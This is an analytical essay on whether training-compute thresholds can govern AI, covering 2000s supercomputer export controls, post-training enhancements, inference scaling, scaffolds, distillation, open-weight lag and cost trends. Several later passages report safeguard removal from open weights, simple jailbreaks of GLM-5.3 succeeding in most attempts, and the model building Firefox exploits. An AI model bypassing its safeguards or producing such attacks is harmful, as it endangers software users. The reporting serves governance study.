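The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) gives the administration's case for abandoning hardware controls. After a review lasting more than a year, the administration had found "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware", and it named clustering as the most important reason. It wanted to remove most controls, including those on tier 3, but the 1997 law required it to keep an MTOPS limit. Officials also argued that a healthy computer industry was a military asset, and that American manufacturers made over half their sales abroad.

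GAO accepted that clusters had made the system ineffective but objected to how the government justified each increase in the limits. The January 1996 limits rested largely on a Stanford University study that offered no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 when the same study described all machines below 4,000 as uncontrollable. In 1999 GAO noted that nobody had defined "widely available". American companies and their partners dominated the world market, so foreign buyers depended largely on exports that the United States allowed.

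The increase to 190,000 MTOPS had the weakest support. The president's report named ten companies that would be selling servers with 32 Itanium processors in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a machine by May. The old limit also put little burden on exporters, who applied for only 16 licences for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more in 2001 and received 15. The United States also acted without the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose limit was still 28,000 MTOPS.

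The 1997 law required the president to assess the military consequences of each increase in the limit. The report on the 28,000 MTOPS limit covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses at or below that speed. None of the reports that GAO reviewed explained what Russia or China might gain, although both had shown that they could use such machines for military work. According to Defense Department figures, computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the department's computing needs.

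In 1998 the Energy Department concluded that faster computers could help China's nuclear programme more than any other, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests. A country building its first, simple weapons could manage with personal computers. A later study by the department's nuclear security agency found that an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's weapons designers. By these estimates, the government was lifting controls on computers well above the speeds at which they became useful for weapons design. But speed alone was a poor guide to military value. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a report that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer of only 958 MTOPS.

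GAO showed that the government had not established that the harm was small. Whether keeping the old limits could have prevented that harm depends on how well a cluster could replace a single fast machine, and the departments disagreed about this. The State Department told GAO that clustering had made control impossible, while an October 2001 Defense Department analysis found that clusters did not offer comparable capabilities. If Defense was right, the higher limit gave China and Russia capabilities they had struggled to build for themselves.

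The Clinton administration proposed controlling software instead. At the January 2001 briefing, a reporter objected that software crosses borders more easily than crates of computers. Podesta and Deputy Defense Secretary Rudy de Leon replied that they meant large, specialised military programs, not programs a person could buy on a floppy disk. They said the military programs depended on classified data and skilled users and were already controlled. Most of the officials and industry experts GAO interviewed thought the government could not control commercial dual-use software at all.

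### The new measure of 2006

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, a measure that the Wassenaar members had approved the previous December. It is the number of high-precision calculations (64-bit or larger) a computer can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and are used in some specialised supercomputers, and 0.3 for all other processors. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006).

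The formula did not close the gap for clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) tells exporters to add up the performance of all the processors in a machine with a specially designed internal network. For computers connected by Ethernet or another standard network, they count only the fastest computer, as they had under MTOPS. One of the guide's examples, a Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors, rates 6.39 weighted teraflops, more than eight times the limit. A cluster of 1,024 servers, each with four equally fast processors, has as many processors but rates 0.00624 weighted teraflops if connected by Ethernet.

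The government deliberately focused the new measure on special-order machines, which it still hoped to control, and gave up on those that anyone could assemble. The president's justification for the new limit again did not fully address what the law required, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

### Machine limits and training thresholds

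A training threshold applies to all the operations in a run, so clustering does not get around it the way it got around MTOPS limits, which applied to the speed of a single machine. If 25 computers train a model together, the developer has to count the work of all 25, whatever network connects them. Using slower chips makes the run longer but leaves the total roughly the same. The problem with MTOPS limits is more likely to recur in rules that rate chips one at a time.

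Both kinds of rule still have to define what to count together. The 2006 guide decided this by type of network. The EU's AI Act excludes teacher models and most work by other companies from a model's total compute, so developers can combine pieces of work that are each below the threshold, much as buyers in 2000 combined computers.

GAO's complaint about unassessed increases applies more directly to the proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The higher threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, just as higher MTOPS limits kept down the number of licences. But someone would have to test what models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP can do to show that they are harmless.

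Training thresholds miss tools, scaffolds and longer reasoning, much as the licensing system in 2000 did not measure the clusters that people could build from uncontrolled computers with network cards and free software. An official could have estimated a cluster's performance by adding up the performance of its machines and making a deduction for the network. But a scaffold adds no training operations, so regulators have to estimate its contribution from how much better the model performs with it.

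## Capability added after training by tools, scaffolds and longer reasoning

Developers and users can improve a trained model by giving it tools, putting it in an agent scaffold or letting it reason for longer. Researchers call these techniques post-training enhancements when they cost only a small fraction of what the original training cost. They usually measure the effect as compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

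### Measuring an enhancement in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure to compare enhancements tested on different benchmarks. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40% on a benchmark, and 55% with an enhancement. The researcher estimates C′, the compute a developer would need to reach 55% by training alone. The gain is C′ divided by C. Both training runs should use their compute efficiently, because otherwise the measured gain includes the effect of a badly planned run.

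They looked for published results in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, and ran no experiments of their own. In one case, OpenAI researchers tested versions of GPT-3 on mathematical word problems. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to judge whether a solution was correct. The original model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one the judge rated highest. With this method, a version with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that the researchers had fine-tuned to answer directly. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

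Training the judge took little compute. It learned from 7,500 problems with 100 solutions each, at about 200 tokens a solution, or 150 million tokens in total. That is 0.05% of the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used to train GPT-3. With the judge, each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before, because the system had to generate 100 solutions and rate each one.

When Davidson and colleagues found no suitable pair of models, they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. For example, if 200 times as much compute adds 20 points, an enhancement that adds 8 points has a gain of 200^(8/20), or about 8. This method can be very inaccurate. It gave a gain of 1.2 million on one maths benchmark for a Google model that was fine-tuned on scientific papers and took a majority vote among its own answers. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates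 implausibly high.

### Five kinds of enhancement

The survey covers five kinds of enhancement. The table gives an example of each, with the one-time cost as a share of pre-training compute.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | From none to more than 20, depending on the task | 0.1% | Unchanged |
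| Prompting | Chain of thought, in which worked examples lead the model to reason step by step | About 9 on some maths benchmarks, less on others | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores several courses of action and reflects on its failures | More than 10 in programming | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | OpenAI's judge for maths problems | More than 26 in maths | 0.05% | About 200 times |
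| Better data | Orca, a small model fine-tuned on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

According to a summary of Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, the gains are typically between 5 and 30 times on relevant benchmarks. Achieving them took one-time compute of less than 10% of the pre-training compute in every case, and often less than 0.1%.

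These gains apply only to suitable tasks. Toolformer did not translate significantly better, even though it could call a translation system. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 on that task but improved little or not at all on many other language benchmarks. More pre-training, by contrast, tends to help on all kinds of tasks. Researchers may also choose benchmarks that favor their own technique, and a gain is sometimes high only because extra training does little for the task.

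For many scaffolds there is no C′ to estimate, because a model can't do the task at all without them. In 2023, for example, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the resulting agent planned and carried out chemical syntheses. A regulator worried about misuse might care most about cases like this.

Ruiloba Portilla cites a tenfold gain for reasoning models on three maths and science benchmarks. Fine-tuning improves general ability much less. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates an improvement of about 2% when fine-tuning uses 14.4% of the original training compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved far more with about a fifth of the original compute, but that result was in competition mathematics.

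The gain from an enhancement added after training could depend on how much compute was used to train the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain from a new training method as a function of compute, because a method that cuts the compute needed tenfold in a large run may cut it much less in a small one. Davidson and colleagues found that chain of thought usually helped larger models more, but found smaller gains in more recent models.

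### A tenfold gain on both sides of the threshold

A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. With a tenfold gain from an enhancement after training, it performs on suitable tasks like a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold. But the owner of a model actually trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can use the same enhancement, and that model then performs like one trained with 3 × 10^26, so it keeps its tenfold lead.

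Whether this undermines the threshold depends on its purpose. If regulators want to find the most advanced models of the day, the model trained with more compute is still the more advanced of these two. But if they are worried about a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, the smaller model may have reached that level without coming under the rule.

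### Ord's argument about inference

Inference scaling means spending more computation when someone uses a model, for example on longer reasoning or many attempts at the same problem. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025) that it could derail regulation based on training compute. The essay considers how developers might spend the extra computation either on answering users after release or on making training data before release.

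Ord suggested, as a rule of thumb, that each order of magnitude (factor of ten) of extra inference after release is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would gain 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude and perform almost like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Its training compute would still be a tenth of the EU threshold. Ord saw no simple way to count inference toward the threshold, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model.

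The main limit was that many methods stop improving the answer after a certain amount of extra inference. It takes skilled researchers to raise that amount, but they were raising it quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

In October, Ord (2025) wrote in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that inference scaling would "complicate" the strategy of compute thresholds, a more cautious claim than in February, when Ord had written of "breaking" it. Ord also wrote that ten times the inference can be worth three to ten times the pre-training, but that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

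Developers might instead use the extra inference to train better models. A model reasons at length about many problems, and the developer trains a successor to give the resulting answers directly. The successor then reasons at length, and the cycle repeats. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It began with a neural network that suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made a much stronger player. DeepMind had this combination play 25,000 games against itself, trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games, and started again with the improved network. Within 72 hours, the program could win by 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the network played at about the level of a human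 professional without any search.

Unlike Go, most language tasks have no clear winner. Ord listed several ways in which the cycle could stall for language models, including a need for a larger network in each round. The EU would count the computation used for such private training data toward its threshold, unlike the computation used for longer answers. Ord was more worried about secrecy. On his reading, EU oversight starts only when a company deploys a model, so a company could greatly improve its best model before anyone outside knew.

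The evidence in October 2025 was mixed. Ord cited reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. But xAI had reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training, roughly 10^26 FLOP, and Ord saw no significant improvement from it.

### How much training longer reasoning can replace

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla tested the first part of the argument using published results on four benchmarks, grouping them by training compute and by the number of tokens the models generated, then averaging the ten best scores in each group. These averages are the evidence that the gains from longer reasoning level off and that models with more training compute keep their lead.

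The data also show how much extra inference can make up for less training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the tradeoff at 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, but these two token counts imply about 1.2, since 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300.

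Both figures are close to Ord's. Valuing an order of magnitude of inference at 0.7 orders of training gives a rate of 1.4, and a rate of 1.2 is slightly more favourable to inference. Token counts may also overstate the inference compute needed, because a model with less training compute usually has fewer parameters and needs fewer operations per token. The test therefore supports Ord's exchange rate, but casts doubt on the assumption that a user can keep substituting inference for training at that rate for four orders of magnitude.

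Pistillo and Villalobos are more optimistic about how far inference can substitute for training compute. They estimate that two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute usually saves about two orders of magnitude of training compute, and that in maths and coding five to six can save three to four. If so, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^27 on such tasks, but with at least 100,000 times the inference compute. Villalobos also co-wrote the 2023 estimate that Ord and Ruiloba Portilla both cite, so the benchmark data are the only independent check on these rates.

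Those data are limited, since most of the training-compute figures for closed models are estimates and the benchmarks lean towards science and maths. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, in which a model makes many separate attempts and a program picks the best. An example in the survey by Davidson and colleagues suggests that this can replace a good deal of training. A version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 attempts. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. Repeated sampling suits programming because a computer can run the attempts and discard those that fail, which is not possible for most tasks.

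Small models may also benefit least from additional reasoning on the hardest tasks. OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger took nine times as much compute to train. Ruiloba Portilla found that on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from additional reasoning as the smaller one. On some easier benchmarks, the smaller model gained as much or more. The comparison uses only a few reasoning settings for each model, so it is suggestive at best.

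### Scaffolds that strong models write for weak ones

A scaffold can transfer ability from a strong model to a weak one without training. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked various "builder" models to write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The test had 3,900 questions from four benchmarks on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Each builder received 195 sample questions with answers, wrote a scaffold, ran it on the samples, studied the errors and revised it. A researcher then ran the finished scaffold on the full set.

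GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 across the four benchmarks without a scaffold. Its mean score over 57 runs with scaffolds was 0.763, and every run beat 0.488. The full-sized GPT-5.4 scored only 0.619 without a scaffold. The best of the 57 runs used a scaffold built by GPT-5.5 and scored 0.912, slightly below the 0.939 that GPT-5.4-mini reached with a human-designed scaffold.

In the best run, code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.5 had found regularities in the sample questions and turned them into a program of about 1,300 lines. The answers on one benchmark depend mostly on whether a character saw something change, and rules can determine that almost perfectly. Beliefs about other people's beliefs were harder to reduce to rules. On the benchmark that tests them, the eight best scaffolds averaged 99.9% on the simplest questions and 70% on the most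 deeply nested.

A person with a different kind of problem would therefore need a different scaffold. But the strong model only has to write each scaffold once, and anyone with a copy and the weak model can then use it. Denying people access to strong models would not remove all of the gain, because GPT-5.4-mini improved by 0.17 to 0.22 with scaffolds it wrote itself.

Five of the builders also wrote scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model, which gives a rough test of whether the better model keeps its lead. With their scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 0.488 to 0.750 and Gemini's from 0.761 to 0.871. Gemini stayed ahead, but its lead fell from 0.27 to 0.12, partly because it had less room to improve, as it already answered 98% of one benchmark correctly. Scaffolds also lowered its score in 9 of 20 comparisons. The example in which both models improve tenfold is therefore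 too simple, at least for tasks that a program can largely take over.

### Why a model cannot always absorb its scaffold

A developer might try to build the scaffold's benefit into the model by training it on transcripts of scaffolded runs. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on competition mathematics. Their scaffold arranged calls to the model in a tree, where the calls at the bottom each proposed a solution and those above combined the proposals into new ones. With 85 calls per problem, the scaffolded model solved 43.6%. The same model, trained on the transcripts and answering in one pass, levelled off near 36%, up from about 31% before training. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the gap between training and scaffolding disappeared.

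The same pattern appeared in very small models trained from scratch on bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle. More data, longer training and different transcript formats did not help a student of the same size catch up, but using a larger student or a simpler scaffold did.

Gai and colleagues also give a proof for the problem of finding a path through a network of one-way links. Suppose a model can answer only whether a link runs from one point to another. A scaffold can call the model repeatedly, record the points it has reached and work outwards until it finds the target or runs out of points. For N points this takes at most N² calls. A student that replaces the scaffold has to process the whole network and determine whether a path exists.

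A language model has a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, this limits it to problems in a class called TC0, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. A short chain of thought doesn't remove this limit. If the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, there are few enough possible chains for a circuit to check them all in parallel. Path-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, which contains the problems a certain kind of idealised machine can solve with very little memory. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 does not contain all of NL. If they are right, a language model with only a short chain of thought cannot solve every path-finding problem.

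The proof depends on that conjecture and does not cover the long chains of thought that reasoning models use. In a separate experiment on 20-step arithmetic problems, a model trained to write out 19 or 20 of the steps did as well as one with a scaffold.

The student improved from 31% to 36%, so a round of training in Ord's cycle of reasoning and retraining can keep some of the gain from extra inference. Gai and colleagues needed a larger model to keep all of it, and compute thresholds count the additional compute needed to train one. Their evidence comes from small models, however, and a company with a large model may improve it further before reaching the same limit.

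### Gains from outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "non-model gains" in *Position* for improvements that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training. They divide these gains into three groups. Inference gains come from using more computation when the model runs. Systems gains come from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gains come from things the model's developer does not have, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware.

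Goemans and colleagues give Google's Big Sleep as an example of a systems gain. It combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for a hacking campaign in 2025. Asset gains are harder to assess because outsiders cannot test them. Goemans and colleagues cite the 2023 survey for the claim that specialised data can help as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training. This claim probably refers to the fine-tuning on scientific papers, where the survey's method gave some implausible results.

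Developers test models before release, but they cannot try every scaffold that someone might build later. Goemans and colleagues write that once a scaffold's recipe is known, "it proliferates freely", unlike a proprietary model. The file plainly does, but it is less certain that the benefit spreads as easily, since the theory-of-mind scaffolds were specific to their benchmarks and often made a stronger model worse. The 2023 survey proposed a "safety buffer", in which developers would apply protective measures before a model reached a dangerous level, to leave room for later enhancements by others.

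The main objection is that base models still determine what scaffolds and longer reasoning can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known agents used models at or near the frontier, and the scaffold mini-swe-agent solved more software-repair tasks with a newer model. Goemans and colleagues accept that the most capable systems will continue to need the most capable models. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous result even if the frontier does not move. Both can be right, since the objection concerns which systems are most capable and the reply concerns who can reach a given level of capability. Goemans and colleagues conclude that rules for models should be supplemented rather than replaced.

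### Who can afford each gain

Many of these enhancements cost almost nothing to set up. Fine-tuning Toolformer took about 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 running at half its peak speed could do in less than six hours. Labour can cost more than computing. To improve one model that checks maths solutions, people labelled 800,000 reasoning steps as right or wrong. At five seconds a step, that is more than 1,100 hours of work, while the training took about 0.001% of the compute used for the original model. Gains that depend on particular assets are open only to the few organisations, mostly governments, that hold those assets.

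The number of chips needed for heavy inference depends on the number of answers. A model with 100 billion parameters that normally writes answers of 1,000 tokens would generate 10 million tokens per answer with 10,000 times the inference. At two operations per parameter for each token, each answer would take 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or a little over an hour on one H100 at the same 50% of peak speed. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training, so the real figure might be several hours, which a small company could easily pay for. A service giving a million such answers a day would need at least 47,000 H100s running constantly, more than half the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site.

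Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a country or company uses inference scaling, but they can hardly stop it from generating a few expensive answers. Ord makes a similar distinction about stolen or freely downloadable models. Anyone running a model at scale still has to pay for inference, so the weights are worth less than if all the ability came from training. But someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few answers, and inference scaling increases the number of models that could supply them.

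## How capability spreads through distillation and open-weight models

Extra inference helps only those who have a capable model to run. A company that cannot afford to train one from scratch can distil a stronger model or download an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can run and modify. The two routes are connected because several of the Chinese companies accused of distilling American models publish the weights of the resulting models.

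### Training a student on a stronger model's answers

To distil a closed model, a developer first collects questions in the areas where its own model, the student, is weak. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, through the interface that ordinary customers use, and saves the answers along with any reasoning the teacher shows. It throws out bad answers where it can, for instance by running code or comparing a maths result with a known solution. Then it fine-tunes the student to predict the saved text token by token, as in pre-training but with worked answers instead of web pages.

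A developer that owns the teacher can train the student on more than generated text. The teacher computes a probability for every possible next token, and the student can learn from all of these probabilities instead of only the token the teacher chose. Epoch AI uses "distillation" only for this method and treats training on generated text as a related one. Outsiders usually see only the text. OpenAI has also hidden the full reasoning of its models since o1, partly to stop competitors from training on it.

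Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) described a very cheap case of distillation in *s1*. They gathered 59,000 questions, mostly in maths and science, and collected reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 of these examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven H100-hours, which cost roughly $20 to rent. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, they performed about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. Pre-training the Qwen model took around 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, as estimated with the formula 6ND, which is nearly 300,000 times as much.

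On the 2024 AIME, an American math competition with 30 questions, the model's score rose from 8 correct answers to 15. It reached 17 when the researchers made the model continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. The teacher model scored 18. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 H100-hours and gave little further improvement.

The test had only thirty questions, and Qwen had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the 1,000 examples mostly trained it to use ability it already had. A weaker model trained on the same examples would probably have gained much less.

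Distillation transfers knowledge less easily than it transfers a way of working. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the same student model rose from 49% to about 60%, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73%. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) had found a starker example in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, when they trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy, and they improved little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

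The student also lacks the protections that the teacher's provider runs outside the model, such as customer identity checks and separate programs that block dangerous requests. It can learn to refuse some requests as the teacher does, but only if its developer leaves the teacher's refusals in the training data.

### What others can do with published weights

A company that offers a closed model can suspend an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it loses these controls over the copies people download. Anyone with a copy can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

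People who download an open-weight model start with a model that someone else has already trained. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes the strongest open-weight model of late 2026 as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released in July. Moonshot did the post-training itself, but anyone with K3's weights, enough chips and good researchers could have tried something similar. Post-training can be expensive, as the reported compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning shows. Narrow fine-tuning like that in *s1* costs almost nothing by comparison, and a scaffold requires no training.

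Running the largest models still takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, so at four bits each the weights fill 1.5 terabytes, and it takes at least 19 H100s to hold one copy. A small company can rent that many. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models which fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

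In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers showed how a person might use GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to attack Firefox users. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive the update, and each fix reveals the flaw it repairs. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

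GLM-5.3 has safeguards, but in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques. The same techniques failed against the safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. They also point out that defenders can use GLM-5.3 to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

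### How far open-weight models are behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the closed frontier. Raschka uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader that day was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points.

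Open-weight models fall another day behind each day until somebody publishes a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

In October 2026, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity, using a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that draws on cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That put it between GPT-5.4, released in March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, which scored 162. The lag of six to seven months is the time from those two releases to mid-October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

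Timing explains part of the difference between the two estimates. Epoch AI published its figure a week before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out, by Raschka's count. By mid-October that lag would have grown to five or six months, unless another open-weight model had overtaken K3. So the general lag may have been nearly as long as the cybersecurity lag then.

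The gap also seems to depend on the subject. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi did about as well on three new ranges as an Anthropic model from June, although neither completed the hardest one. Kimi's weights came out about five months after the Anthropic model, compared with a gap of 64 days on the general index. Five months is consistent with AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, which put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

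AISI's ranges were new, so developers could not prepare for them, which may explain some of the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same problem with GLM-5.2. Standard coding benchmarks reportedly placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's own software test it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

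The general lag of three months therefore probably understates the lag on unfamiliar work. Raschka also counts only closed models that were publicly available, and their developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI had found an average general lag of four months between January and May 2026, so the lag has stayed roughly constant while the frontier advanced.

### The price of using a model and the compute to train it

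The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). The paper estimates the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 two years later, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

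In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts this fall in price at roughly 725-fold. That is far steeper than the average of 13-fold a year, which would give a fall of only about 47-fold over 18 months.

This is the price of using a model, which is a poor guide to how much compute a developer needs to train one. The price can fall even as training compute rises. Suppose a developer replaces a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens with a 20-billion-parameter model that was trained on 20 trillion tokens and scores the same. Each token now takes a fifth of the computation to generate, but by the formula 6ND, training compute has doubled from 1.2 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

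Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight language models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower the price of an answer without changing the number of operations in a training run.

### When a capability falls below a fixed threshold

Training does get more efficient, though, and this gradually weakens any fixed threshold. Suppose a capability needs C₀ FLOP of training compute today, and the requirement falls by a factor of k each year. After t years a developer needs C₀/k^t. The requirement has fallen tenfold when k^t = 10, which gives

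t = 1/log₁₀(k).

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would drop below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years if k is 3, and after one year if k is 10. Mistakenly using Roodman's 13 for k would give less than 11 months.

The best-supported estimate of k is about 3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers models from 2012 to 2023 and estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, k is about 2.8 and the compute needed falls tenfold in 2.2 years. The confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years.

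The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it leaves out reasoning training and most other post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later used benchmark scores and estimated higher rates. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the figure was about 4 a year, which would mean a tenfold fall in 1.7 years. For current models, 3 is probably too low, but nobody has shown that k is close to 10.

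xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 after using an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Another developer could match it with less compute than the threshold after about three and a half years, in August 2028, if k is 3, or by October 2026 if k is 10.

The formula assumes that k is the same at every scale. Some training methods save less compute in small runs, so the compute requirement may fall more slowly as it shrinks. Distillation has the opposite effect, because a developer with access to a strong teacher model can reach a given score with less compute of its own. The legal counts leave out the teacher's compute.

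### Why the largest investors still get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper training has two effects. Better algorithms and cheaper chips let more developers reach a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. The same improvements let each developer get more out of its existing budget, which they call the performance effect. Large investors can therefore keep an advantage as training gets cheaper, because the developer with the largest budget can use the improvements to reach levels that nobody has reached before.

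Suppose one developer can use 10^26 FLOP for a training run and another can use 10^24, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k = 3 each year. The smaller developer needs about 4.2 years to match what the larger one can do today. By then, the larger one can use the same 10^26 FLOP to do what would have taken 10^28 at the start. It therefore stays 4.2 years ahead and reaches each new capability first, including the dangerous ones.

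Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that governments should concentrate on the largest investors, who can test for new dangers and warn others before a capability spreads. They also want governments to prepare for that spread. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview followed this pattern. In April 2026, the company judged the model too good at building cyberattacks for general release and gave it to selected defenders first. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In their view, similar abilities reached open-weight models five months later with GLM-5.3.

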